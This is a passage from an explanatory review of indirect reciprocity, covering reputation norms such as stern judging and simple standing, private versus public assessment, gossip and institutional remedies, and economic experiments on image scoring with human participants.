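Simple standing has the same condition as stern judging. Its followers act the same way as donors, the share of good people is the same, and a good name is again worth b. The two norms differ in how they treat someone who helps everybody. In the example with 5% errors, people who follow either norm earn an average of 1.90 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. An indiscriminate helper earns 1.85 under simple standing, because they waste 1 whenever they meet one of the 5% of people who are bad. Under stern judging they earn 1.715, because helping bad people also damages their own name.

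So indiscriminate helpers can't drift into the population as they do under image scoring. This protection depends on mistakes, which give some recipients a bad reputation that indiscriminate helpers wrongly ignore. With an error rate of 0.1%, indiscriminate helpers' disadvantage under simple standing is only 0.001, so chance could easily outweigh it in a small population.

Stern judging became famous through a simulation by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) in *Stern-Judging*. The simulation had 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own third-order assessment rule. Within a tribe, people copied the action rules of those who earned more. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the losing tribe's assessment rule shifted towards the winner's. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, for 10,000 generations each, and stern judging was the most successful norm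 whichever kind of conflict they used. They attribute its success to its simplicity, since each encounter has one good move and one bad one, and a single good move is always enough to restore a reputation.

That result depends partly on the set-up, in which everyone in a tribe shared one assessment rule and rules spread by helping one tribe defeat another. It still needs explaining, because stern judging is stable under no wider a range of conditions than simple standing. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging's advantage comes from the larger losses it imposes on deviators. They compared both norms against all 15 alternative action rules, and deviators lost more on average under stern judging, whether helpers gave up a little or a lot.

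Other norms among the eight can tolerate more errors. When the donor's old reputation affects the new one, a good name can be worth more or less than b. The general formula is

V = (extra help received − extra cost paid) / (1 − persistence),

where persistence is how much likelier a good donor is than a bad one to come out of their next turn with a good name. Under staying (L7), a bad donor who meets a bad recipient remains bad whatever they do, so a bad name lasts longer and people have more reason to avoid it. With 5% assessment errors and b = 3, a good name is worth about 3.15, and b/c only has to exceed about 1.06. Under consistent standing it is worth only 2.9, because bad people help each other. Glynatsi and colleagues found that staying is stable over the widest range of error rates of all eight.

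Donors could also give people more reason to avoid a bad name by harming bad recipients instead of merely refusing to help them. Suppose a donor can give up 1 to take 2 away from a bad recipient and still keep a good name. When errors are rare, a good name is then worth b + 2, or 5 instead of 3. But donors also punish people whom observers have misjudged, which lowers the average payoff from 1.90 to 1.75 at a 5% error rate. Refusal alone sustains cooperation here once b/c exceeds about 1.11, so punishment is worthwhile only when the benefit of helping barely exceeds its cost.

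### Easier ways back

The leading eight require a bad donor who meets a good recipient to help before they can be good again. Murase and Hilbe dropped this requirement and found another class of stable cooperative norms, which they call the secondary sixteen. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and becomes good again anyway.

This leniency increases the incentive to cheat. A person who refuses to help a good recipient saves c, loses an average of b while their reputation is bad, and then saves another c by refusing again on their next turn as donor. Cheating is therefore a net loss only if b exceeds 2c, whereas under the leading eight it is a net loss whenever b exceeds c. If c = 1, both kinds of norm are stable at b = 3, but only the leading eight are stable at b = 1.5.

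Observers could also help a population recover from errors by changing the recipient's reputation. Some experimental evidence suggests that people sympathise with a defector's victim, so they might treat a person as good after someone has refused to help them. They might instead conclude that the person deserved it. Murase and Hilbe found that updating recipients' reputations can speed up recovery, but that norms that correct errors quickly generally need a larger benefit from cooperation to remain stable.

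### Norms that make every strategy earn the same

The stability test requires helping to be strictly better than refusing when the norm calls for help, and strictly worse when it doesn't. Glynatsi and colleagues also examined norms under which helping and refusing are always equally good. They call these norms equalizers, because anyone who joins the population earns the same as everyone else, whatever they do. Equalizers resemble the zero-determinant strategies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some of which let one player fix the other's average payoff.

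To balance the two choices exactly, observers have to assign some reputations at random. If donors help only good recipients and a good name is worth b, helping must raise the chance of deserving a good name by

c / ((1 − 2m)b).

With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.05, that comes to 37 percentage points. Generous scoring meets this condition if observers forgive 63% of refusals. Cautious scoring, another equalizer, works the same way when the recipient is good. When the recipient is bad, observers treat 37% of helpers as good and never forgive a refusal. These percentages describe the judgments observers intend to make, before the 5% they get wrong.

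Both norms make helping and refusing equally attractive, but they lead to very different levels of cooperation. Under generous scoring, 92.5% of people have a good reputation, and everyone earns an average of 1.85 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. Under cautious scoring, half the population has a bad reputation and everyone earns an average of 1. In each population, somebody who always helps earns the same as somebody who never does.

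Equalizers are therefore Nash equilibria but not evolutionarily stable, so people who always refuse to help can spread by drift as easily as people who always help. The leading eight prevent this because deviators earn strictly less.

### Groups with one bad member

A donor in the donation game can refuse Dan without hurting anyone else. But if people working on a shared project stop contributing because one member has a bad reputation, the members with good reputations often suffer too.

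*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using a public goods game. Each member of a randomly chosen group can pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally among all members. R is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of members. If all three members of a group contribute and R = 2, each gains 1. A member who holds back while the other two contribute gains 4/3, so each is tempted to hold back, although the group does best when everyone contributes.

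Observers judge each member by the member's action, the member's previous reputation, and how many of the other members are good. For groups of three, this gives 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and action rule. Wei and colleagues searched all of them for stable combinations in which people cooperate, with a 2% rate for each kind of error.

At R = 2, there were 656. The number fell to 250 at R = 1.5 and to 128 at R = 1.1, where contributing to the pot creates little extra value. These 128 also produced the most cooperation, with payoffs above 90% of the maximum. They share a principle that the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt":

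- When both other members are good, a member who contributes becomes or stays good, and one who holds back becomes bad.
- When exactly one of the others is bad, a good member holds back and stays good.

This determines five of the twelve judgments in the assessment rule. The other seven can each be good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 assessment rules, each with one matching action rule. In groups of two, the same principle reproduces the leading eight.

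Withholding contributions when only one of the other two members is bad also hurts an innocent member, but a rule that waited until both were bad would hardly ever punish anyone. Defectors are rare at first, and a rare defector almost always ends up with good people. If 2% of people are bad, about 3.9% of the pairs a member meets contain one bad person, and only 0.04% contain two. For the same reason, observers' judgments of groups with two bad members have little effect on stability.

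Mistakes also reduce payoffs more in groups. When observers wrongly label someone bad, one donor refuses to help them in the donation game, while two members hold back in a group of three. Each percentage point of wrongful bad labels therefore lowers a group's payoff by about 2%, and each percentage point of accidental failures to contribute lowers it by about 3%, because the failure itself also reduces the payoff.

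Wei and colleagues' principle is necessary for cooperation to emerge only when the benefit of cooperation is small, so their description of it as necessary and sufficient is too strong. In their own search at R = 2, 528 of the 656 stable combinations don't follow it, although they produce less cooperation. The principle seems to extend to larger groups, since the 2,048 best combinations in groups of four also followed it.

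### When good reputations collapse

Under any third-order norm in the donation game, the share of good people settles at the same level regardless of where it starts. Under the leading eight, even a population in which almost everyone has a bad reputation will recover. However, Wei and colleagues found that in groups of three, 12 of the 128 successful combinations can lead to two outcomes. Most people end up good if enough are good at the start; otherwise, almost everyone ends up bad and hardly anyone contributes.

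The danger comes from assessment rules that make it hard for bad people to recover unless the others in their group are good. Under the strictest of these rules, a bad person deserves a good name only if they contribute in a group where both other members are good. If 90% of people are good, a bad person has an 81% chance of meeting two good people in any round. If 10% are good, the chance is 1%, and good people can be wrongly labeled bad faster than bad people recover.

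In a rough calculation, the tipping point can lie at about 5% good people. Under the strictest recovery rule, the share of good people rises to about 94% if it starts above that point and falls to about 0.2% if it starts below. The calculation assumes that observers wrongly label 5% of deserving people bad and one in 10,000 undeserving people good, that nobody fails to contribute by accident, and that good people who follow the action rule always deserve to stay good.

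Accidental failures to contribute can make cooperation in a population collapse, and making them rarer again may not restore it. Physicists call this hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Under the strictest rules, the collapse persists even when accidental failures almost never happen.

Wei and colleagues found this trap only when observers were far more likely to wrongly label people bad than to wrongly label them good. In the example they examined most closely, the trap didn't appear when wrongful bad labels were at most about 20 times as common as wrongful good ones. Wrongful good labels make it harder to spot defectors, but they also give a disgraced population a few good people with whom others can start to rebuild their reputations. The researchers suggest that communities could avoid the trap by offering fair second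 chances or limiting false accusations.

### What the models take for granted

A norm can be stable without being likely to arise. If nobody helps anyone, a good reputation brings no benefit, so universal refusal is stable under all these norms. People who learn from experience may still start cooperating. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, simulated agents that learned by trial and error could move from universal refusal to any of the leading eight. Cooperation was then stable if their discount factor exceeded c/b. But in each case the assessment rule was already in place, and the agents only had to learn how to act under it.

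Murase and Hilbe simulated competition among all 2,080 third-order norms. People in the simulations could adopt new assessment rules as well as new action rules, and they could disagree about each other's reputations. Cooperation rarely evolved in a population where everyone interacted with everyone. It evolved reliably when the population was divided into groups, and the most successful norm was standing (L1), not stern judging.

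The stability results assume that they can't. The results also assume a very large population, only two possible reputations, and a single norm that everyone but a few deviators follows. A deviator may act differently but can't change how people judge each other. Glynatsi and colleagues call shared opinion "a strong idealization" but consider it a useful starting point.

Shared opinion matters so much because a justified refusal has to look justified to everyone. If everyone wrongly decides that Ann is bad, Ben can refuse to help her and keep his good reputation. If only Ben makes that mistake, everyone else sees him refuse a good person and thinks worse of him, and some of them may then refuse to help him. Norms that are equally stable when opinions are shared can differ sharply in stability when opinions diverge. According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms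 in indirect reciprocity* (2023), simple standing can then remain evolutionarily stable, while stern judging can't.

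## What happens when people disagree about who is good

When observers judge independently, two people can follow the same norm and still reach opposite verdicts on the same act. Researchers call such independent judgment private assessment, as opposed to public assessment, where everyone shares one opinion of each person. Most of the leading eight norms fail to sustain cooperation when opinions are private.

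### How one misreading spreads

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all follow stern judging and think well of each other. Ben helps Cara, but Ann mistakes this for a refusal and decides that Ben is bad. Nobody makes another mistake.

1. Ann meets Ben and refuses to help him, as stern judging requires. Ben and Cara think Ben is good, so they now think Ann is bad.
2. Cara meets Ann and refuses to help her. Ben approves. Ann thinks she herself is good, so she decides that Cara is bad.
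3. Ben helps Cara again. Ann sees him help a bad person, so she still thinks he is bad.

From now on Ann refuses to help the other two, they refuse to help her, and each refusal confirms the other side's belief that the refuser is bad. The split is permanent, even though all three apply the norm correctly. Under simple standing, helping never makes someone bad, so Ann would have forgiven Ben at step 3.

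Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, calculated how often a population recovers from a single disagreement like this one. Under two of the norms, stern judging and judging, a population of n people splits permanently with probability 1/n, which is one third for three people and 2% for 50. Under the other six norms, a population of 50 always or almost always recovers.

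Recovery can still be slow, taking about 175 rounds on average under stern judging in a population of 50. Under simple standing it takes about 50 rounds, roughly the time until Ben is next a donor. The four slower norms all condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies the same judgment as the key to recovery speed when reputations can take any value between good and bad.

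### How the leading eight fare

Hilbe and colleagues then simulated populations of 50 people who kept making mistakes. In each round, they picked a donor and a recipient at random. Both always learned what the donor did, and everyone else had a 90% chance of seeing it. Each observer had a 5% chance of misreading the act. The researchers recorded what each person thought of everyone else in a table called an image matrix, which they updated after every round.

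With these numbers, about 45 people learn of each act, and on average more than two of them misread it. Under stern judging, one disagreement takes 175 rounds to clear up, and in that time people make about 400 new misreadings.

The researchers set b = 5 and c = 1 and let people copy those who earned more. Each norm competed separately against people who always help and people who always refuse. The table gives the share of time the population spent on each strategy.

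| Norm | The norm | Always help | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| L8, judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The 50% figure for judging is misleading, because people who follow that rule end up thinking everyone is bad and never help. Standing and staying produce the same cycle of indiscriminate helpers and defectors as image scoring.

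L3 to L6 fail because they let a bad person become good by refusing to help another bad person, so defectors clear their names by refusing each other. In a population with equal shares of defectors, indiscriminate helpers and followers of the norm, the followers judged defectors good 31% of the time under L3 and L4, 42% under L5 and 50% under L6 (stern judging). Once defectors had taken over, a single newcomer who followed one of these norms had less than a one in 1,000 chance of displacing them. Simple standing (L3) can therefore be stable once everyone follows it and still be almost absent in the long run.

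Even consistent standing produced only moderate cooperation. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of seeing an act, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. Even if everyone followed consistent standing and saw every act, people cooperated less than 70% of the time once the error rate passed 5%.

In simulations of private assessment, *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) found that some populations instead settle into a stable mix of discriminators and indiscriminate helpers, although cooperation was generally less stable than under public assessment.

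### Why stern judging turns reputations into coin flips

A short calculation shows why stern judging collapses. Let g be the share of all opinions that are favorable, and let x = 2g − 1, so that x is 1 if everyone thinks everyone is good and 0 if opinions are evenly split. Under stern judging, an observer should approve of a donor exactly when the two of them agree about the recipient. If their opinions are independent, they agree with probability g² + (1 − g)², which equals (1 + x²)/2. If observers also reach the wrong verdict with probability m, then after each round of judgments

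new x = (1 − 2m)x².

Squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller, so x shrinks to zero. If m = 0.05 and 95% of opinions are favorable at the start, the favorable share falls to 86%, 74%, 60%, 52% and then 50%. According to *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), Uchida and Sasaki proved in 2013 that with private opinions and errors, half of the opinions about each person end up favorable, whatever that person's strategy. A defector is then as likely to receive help as anyone else.

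This calculation assumes that observers make errors of judgment, whereas those in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations misread acts. According to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), the two kinds of error have similar effects when nearly everyone is thought good. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) tracks agreement separately from reputation and finds that private assessment reduces agreement to a minimum under the norms called "stern judging" and "judging".

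An average can hide how much people disagree. If half of all opinions are favorable, each person might have the approval of half the population, which would make reputations useless. Alternatively, half the people might be admired by everyone and the rest despised by everyone, which would make reputations perfectly clear. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, were the first to derive the whole distribution mathematically, meaning how many people have the approval of any given share of the population.

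In their model, everyone observes the same act and updates their opinion at the same time, which keeps opinions partly aligned. In other models, each observer watches a different act by the same donor. If everyone else is a discriminator with independent opinions, observers can't distinguish a donor who refuses bad people from one who refuses the same number at random. Under stern judging or simple standing, a donor's reputation therefore depends only on how often they help. The donor should help everyone if helping more often benefits them, and nobody otherwise. This may be why simple standing is stable in some models of private assessment but not in others.

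Assessment is partly public and partly private when a society is divided into groups and the members of each group share one opinion of everybody. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* proves that this becomes fully private assessment as the number of groups grows without limit, and *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* also uses such groups. When two equal groups use stern judging with 5% errors and each group watches different acts, members think well of 95% of their own group but only half of the other. Cooperation can still resist defectors if b/c exceeds about 1.7, but much of the help goes to members of the helper's own group.

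### Why random forgiveness fails

Forgiving a refusal works in generous tit-for-tat because only two people are involved, but under the leading eight, third parties judge the forgiveness.

Forgiveness can take two forms. A donor can sometimes help a person they think is bad, or an observer can sometimes judge someone good when the norm calls for a bad judgment. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* calls the first action generosity and the second assessment generosity.

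Suppose Ann thinks Dan is bad but helps him anyway. Under the four norms that condemn such help, everyone who shares her opinion of Dan may think worse of her. In the calculation for stern judging, half of all opinions end up unfavorable no matter how generous donors are in this way.

Generous verdicts help more, but they also benefit defectors. Suppose observers follow stern judging but overturn half of their bad verdicts at random, with b = 5, c = 1, 5% errors and each observer watching a different act. Discriminators are in good standing with 88% of observers, indiscriminate helpers with 92% and defectors with 58%. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator earns 3.52 and an indiscriminate helper earns 3.60. Indiscriminate helpers therefore spread, and defectors can then exploit them. If b/c is below about 2.9, defectors do better than discriminators even before indiscriminate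 helpers spread.

Under generous scoring, verdicts don't depend on the recipient, so disagreements about recipients don't affect them. But generous scoring leaves people indifferent between helping and refusing. To give discriminators an advantage, a remedy has to make people's opinions agree or make verdicts more accurate.

### A public institution

The most direct solution is for one body to judge everyone and publish its verdicts, as credit bureaus do for borrowers. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models a board whose members each form an opinion of a person. The board declares the person good if enough members think so. If errors of judgment and accidental failures to help each occur 2% of the time, one shared verdict raises the share of favorable opinions under stern judging from 50% to about 96%.

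The best board depends on the norm. Stern judging and simple standing do best with a strict board, which requires every member to approve. Image scoring and shunning do best with a tolerant board, which requires only one member to approve and so can interrupt the chains of refusals these norms produce. If two members each misjudge 2% of people independently, a strict board condemns about 4% of deserving people, while a tolerant board condemns 0.04%. With a suitable board, all four norms could support high cooperation, and two members were usually enough.

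To find out why anyone would give up their own judgment, the researchers introduced one person who trusted the board into a population of discriminators who didn't. Under stern judging, trust in a strict board spread readily because its first follower saved money. Before many people follow the board, it gives most people a bad reputation, so the first follower refuses to help them. Half the population thinks badly of that follower, but people judge everyone else just as badly. As more people follow the board, reputations improve and cooperation rises.

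Trust in a tolerant board usually doesn't spread under stern judging, because the first person to trust the board thinks most people are good and gives up payoff to help them, but still has a bad reputation with half the population. Trust spreads only if the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping, b/c, is above about 50.

Once everyone trusts the board, a person who goes back to relying on their own judgment will sometimes refuse to help someone the board calls good, and others will punish them for it. The model therefore explains how an existing institution could win and keep people's trust, but not who would set one up.

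### Gossip

Earlier theorists often justified assuming shared opinions by imagining that one observer tells everyone else what happened. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) suggests that this might have been roughly true when news was rare and small parties of travellers carried it. More often, people hear different things from different acquaintances.

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip a population needs to sustain cooperation. Each person first judges every donor on one randomly chosen act. Then, in each round of gossip, everyone asks a random peer about each person and adopts the peer's opinion. After T rounds in a population of N, disagreement falls to e^(−τ) times its initial level, where τ = T/N.

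Let r = b/c, let m be the rate of misjudgments, and let e be the rate of accidental failures to help. Under stern judging, discriminators can resist invasion if r exceeds r* = 1/((1 − 2m)(1 − e)), the minimum with public assessment, and if τ exceeds

τ* = ln[r(r − 2a) / ((r − a)(r − r*))], where a = 1/(2(1 − m)).

With both error rates at 2%, τ* is about 0.12 when b/c is 5 and 0.21 when it is 3. A population of 100 then needs 12 or 21 rounds of asking around between one set of observations and the next, and a population of 1,000 needs ten times as many.

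Enough gossip to keep out defectors doesn't bring much cooperation by itself. The share of favorable opinions in a population of discriminators, calculated from the same model with b/c = 5, rises slowly:

| Rounds of gossip among 100 people | Share of favorable opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 56% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 100 | 90% |
| No limit | 96% |

Donors refuse anyone they think is bad, so after 12 rounds of gossip they still refuse more than two in five recipients. Even 100 rounds don't match the results of a public verdict.

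In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016), Giardini and Vilone likewise concluded that cooperation needs a lot of gossip, in a model where people use gossip to exclude defectors. In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), Murase and Hilbe used a more general model and obtained the same critical amount of gossip as Kawakatsu and colleagues. Glynatsi and colleagues point to that line of work as a way to treat public and private assessment in one framework.

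People need more gossip when errors creep in as it is passed on. If errors are common enough, even unlimited gossip is worse than a public verdict. But people need less gossip when the errors favor good reports, because they come to agree that most others are good. Under stern judging, a strong bias towards bad reports can also help by creating agreement, but a mild one does harm. Under simple standing, any bias towards bad reports makes it harder to keep out defectors.

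These results assume that everyone gossips equally and has the same bias. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open what happens when people gossip mainly within their own group, or speak well of insiders and badly of outsiders.

### Judging from the donor's point of view

Cara could have avoided the original quarrel by asking what Ann believed about Ben. If Ann thought he was bad, she was right by her own judgment to refuse him, and Cara could still think well of her. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, call this empathy. In their model, observers judge a donor using the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E and their own opinion otherwise.

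In simulations of 100 people, average cooperation rose from near zero to near one as empathy (E) increased. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when empathy was high, but image scoring did better when empathy was low, because it doesn't require observers to have an opinion of the recipient.

Kawakatsu and colleagues proved that a certain amount of gossip is mathematically equivalent to a certain amount of empathy, which here means judging from the donor's view. With b/c = 5 and 2% errors, the minimum of 12 rounds of gossip among 100 people is equivalent to observers taking the donor's view in about 11% of judgments. With b/c = 3, they must do so in about 19%.

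Whether copying higher earners makes people more empathetic depends on how empathetic they are at the start. Under stern judging, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and 2% errors, a population of discriminators that starts with empathy (E) above roughly one quarter moves towards about three quarters. A population that starts below that level loses its empathy, and then defectors take over. Under simple standing, empathy doesn't last in the long run, because indiscriminate helpers spread alongside it and reduce the need for it.

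Empathy also lets donors benefit from lying. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note in their work on institutions that a donor could claim to think badly of every recipient, refuse to help any of them, and still keep a good reputation. To prevent this, observers would have to know what the donor really thought.

### Scores instead of labels

People can also keep a tally instead of calling each other simply good or bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models observers who each give every other person a score from −5 to +5. They add 1 for an act they approve of and subtract 1 for an act they disapprove of. They treat anyone with a score of 0 or more as good and otherwise apply the leading eight as before.

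With the tally, isolated mistakes rarely change an observer's opinion of someone. Suppose Ben always acts as an observer would want, but the observer misreads 5% of what he does. With two labels, the observer thinks he is bad 5% of the time. With the eleven-point scale, Ben's score usually stays near the top, and to fall from the top to below zero, it takes six more misreadings than correct readings. In the long run, his score is below zero about one time in 47 million.

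Schmid and colleagues repeated the 2018 contests with the same benefit, cost and error rate. This time, populations followed the norms of standing, consistent standing or staying more than 80% of the time, and cooperation was close to 90%. Even with a 10% error rate, cooperation stayed above 80%. Judging, which had previously produced no cooperation, became a fairly successful norm, although it remained more fragile than the other three.

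Stern judging still failed completely, and L3 to L5 did little better. A finer scale reduces errors, but these norms reward a defector for refusing to help another defector even when observers see everything correctly. The researchers conclude that under private assessment a successful norm must also condemn a bad person who refuses to help another bad person, which only four of the leading eight norms do.

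In the simulations, medium-sized scales produced the most cooperation. On a longer scale, someone who has reached +5 can refuse good people six times before an observer stops helping. Consistent standing did worse with three scores than with two labels, its share falling from 89% to 46%.

### Looking twice before condemning

An observer who knows that mistakes happen can take them into account when judging an act. Morsky and colleagues have modelled such Bayesian observers, who combine what they see with what they already believed. Suppose an observer thinks 95% of people are good, and that a good person's act looks bad 5% of the time and a bad person's act 95% of the time. After one act that looks bad, the chance that the person is good is

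(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 50%.

In a mostly good population, it takes two bad-looking acts to reduce the chance that someone is good to 5%, so a Bayesian observer should wait for more evidence before condemning anyone for a single act. If only half the population is good, one bad-looking act is enough to reduce the chance to 5%. Bayesian reasoning can therefore protect a good reputation from a single misreading, but it offers little protection once opinions are evenly split.

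Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed a simpler rule in *Nature* in 2024. They showed mathematically that people can sustain cooperation by looking at several of a person's actions and forgiving some bad ones, according to the trade magazine *Lab Manager*. In the simplest version, "look twice, forgive once", an observer condemns only someone who appears to have behaved badly in both of two observed actions.

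With this rule added to the earlier calculation for stern judging, and with 5% errors, the share of favorable opinions rises to 99.7% from any starting point instead of falling to 50%. Defectors pass the test only about 10% of the time, compared with 58% when observers overturned half their bad verdicts at random, because observers who take a second look can usually distinguish a habit from an accident. Unlike under random forgiveness, discriminators also outperform both defectors and indiscriminate helpers as long as b/c is between about 1.1 and 10.

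### What each remedy requires people to know

Each remedy requires people to know something beyond the donor's act and the recipient's reputation.

| Remedy | What people must also know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public institution | The board's verdict on each person | Everyone has to trust the same board |
| Gossip | What many peers think of each person | Reports can be wrong, and larger populations need more of them |
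| Donor's point of view | What the donor thought of the recipient | Donors can lie |
| Finer scores | A running score for each person | Observers react slowly when someone changes, and some norms still fail |
| Bayesian reasoning | How common errors and good people are | It helps little once opinions are evenly split |
| Two observations | A second act by each person | Observers may not get a second look |

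A public board is the easiest method for an individual donor, who only has to look up a verdict, so it suits strangers who meet once. Scores and second looks don't require people to trust or talk to anybody, but they do require them to observe the same person repeatedly. The simulations of scores gave people ample opportunity for this. They ran for two million rounds in a population of 90 to let reputations settle, so each person acted as a donor more than 20,000 times.

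Using one remedy can also reduce the benefit of another. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that people who already judged from the donor's point of view generally had less to gain from following a public board, so trust in the board was less likely to spread. Under stern judging, however, trust in a strict board could spread even in a population that judged this way.

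## How people use reputation in experiments

The models assume that people check a recipient's record before helping, and experiments support this well. Under the leading eight norms, observers also excuse a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. In experiments, only some people do this, mostly when the reason for the refusal is easy to find.

### Rewarding people who gave to others

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) turned Nowak and Sigmund's simulation into a game for 79 Swiss students in eight groups. In each of six rounds, every player had one turn as donor and one as recipient. A donor could pay 2 Swiss francs to give the recipient 4. Players used pseudonyms, and donors could see all the recipient's earlier choices. The experimenters told players they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, so nobody could expect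 repayment from the person they helped.

In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher average image scores than those who got nothing. Players who rarely gave saved their money for people with very high scores.

Nine later experiments used the same basic game and also found that people rewarded generosity, but none repeated the original analysis. Russell and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, with 60 people in London in six groups of ten. Over twelve rounds, a computer paired players at random and told each donor how often the recipient had given in their last five turns. Giving cost £0.50 and brought the recipient £2. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above their group's average in that round, and those who got nothing were 0.46 points below it.

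The replication confirmed the main result, but not that stingy players were choosier. The main result also looks less solid in individual decisions, where the recipient's score had a significant effect only after the researchers adjusted it for the group average, which donors didn't see on their screens, and left out players who always or never gave. Many donors refused people with high scores or helped people with low ones.

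Players in the London game finished with less money the more often they gave. This was partly luck, because players whom the computer chose as donors more often had more chances to give and fewer to receive. Russell and colleagues also think that twelve rounds were too few for a good reputation to bring a benefit. *The long-term benefits of human generosity in indirect reciprocity* (Wedekind and Braithwaite, 2002) had found a net long-term benefit from generosity among 114 students.

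### Helping to earn a good name

If Ann helps Ben, who has a good record, she may think he deserves it, or she may want others to see her helping. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) separated these motives by hiding half of the records. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16, with random pairs and roles. Helping cost 6 points and gave the recipient 15. Each player's record covered their last five turns as donor, and donors could see it only in the first 40 rounds or only in the last 40.

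Donors whose own records were hidden couldn't improve their reputation by helping, but they could still reward recipients whose records they saw. The table shows how often donors helped.

| | Recipient's record visible | Recipient's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's record visible** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's record hidden** | 37% | 32% |

Making the donor's record visible raised the rate of helping by 37 percentage points in both columns. So about half of the help from donors with visible records came from wanting a good reputation.

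Seeing the recipient's record raised the average by only 5 points, because some records were good and others bad. But in Engelmann and Fischbacher's statistical model, a typical donor with a hidden record helped about 11% of the time if the recipient had given in two of their last five turns, and 57% if they had given in all five. For a donor with a visible record, the figures are 56% and 86%. People reward generosity even when they have nothing to gain from it, but wanting a good reputation makes them less selective.

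Even when both records were hidden, donors helped 32% of the time. Some may have been generous, while others may have wanted to look good to the experimenter.

Players earned the most with a score of 4, meaning they had helped four times out of five. The profits that Engelmann and Fischbacher report imply that recipients got help about 43% of the time with a score of 3, 64% with a score of 4 and 66% with a score of 5, so the fifth act brought almost no extra help. Players seem to have noticed, because the most common score was 4 among those with visible records and 0 among those with hidden records.

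A quarter of the players helped several times when their record was visible and never when it was hidden. Most of them, 15% of all players, also paid no clear attention to recipients' records. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that players like these would invade a population of image scorers, and the payoffs are consistent with that prediction. Players who worked hard on their image and didn't reward others' generosity earned 1.23 times their group's average, while those who rewarded generosity but cared little about their own image earned 0.69 times the average. If people copied higher earners, players who reward a good record would soon become rare.

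This tests image scoring, not the leading eight norms, because players couldn't see whom a recipient had refused to help.

### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

In a 2001 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, each of 23 groups had six real participants and one planted player who always refused to help. Participants who judged others by standing would excuse anyone who refused to help this player, while those who used image scoring would not.

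Milinski (2016) reports in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that people who had refused the planted player were themselves refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also gave more to everyone else, which would have been pointless if they had expected others to excuse their refusals. In 12 of the groups, donors could also see how the recipient's own recipients had behaved, but this made no obvious difference.

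In *Reputation-based cooperation* (2016), Swakman, Molleman and colleagues had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In six groups, they could also click on one of those decisions to see, for free, the record of the person the recipient had helped or refused. This cost 5 points in another six groups and wasn't possible in the other four.

When context was free, 62.5% of requests for it were about refusals, compared with 87.5% when it cost points. People asked most often about recipients with mixed records, whose decisions alone didn't make clear whether to help them. After people asked about a refusal, the odds that they would help were about 16 times higher if the recipient had refused someone who never helped than if the recipient had refused someone who always did. Context mattered much less when they asked about an act of help. The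 odds were then about 2.8 times higher if the recipient had helped someone who always helped than if the recipient had helped someone who never did.

People in this game helped 55% of the time, even though a donor could expect to lose points by helping. The donor gave up 200 points so that the recipient gained 250, and each act of help stayed on the donor's record for three more turns. Players who judged recipients only by their past decisions helped 4% of those who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times, so each act of help raised the chance of being helped by about 26 percentage points. Even if everyone had behaved like these players, an act of help would have brought the donor only about 190 points in return.

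In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Gong and Yang (2019) let players look up the same kind of context in prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Most individual players responded to it, although a statistical model that sorted behavior into types assigned only 31.7% to types that depend on context. Cooperation improved significantly less when players could see only what their partner had done. With experience, players learned to use a judging score, which accounts for whether the people someone helped deserved it.

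### Why the results conflict

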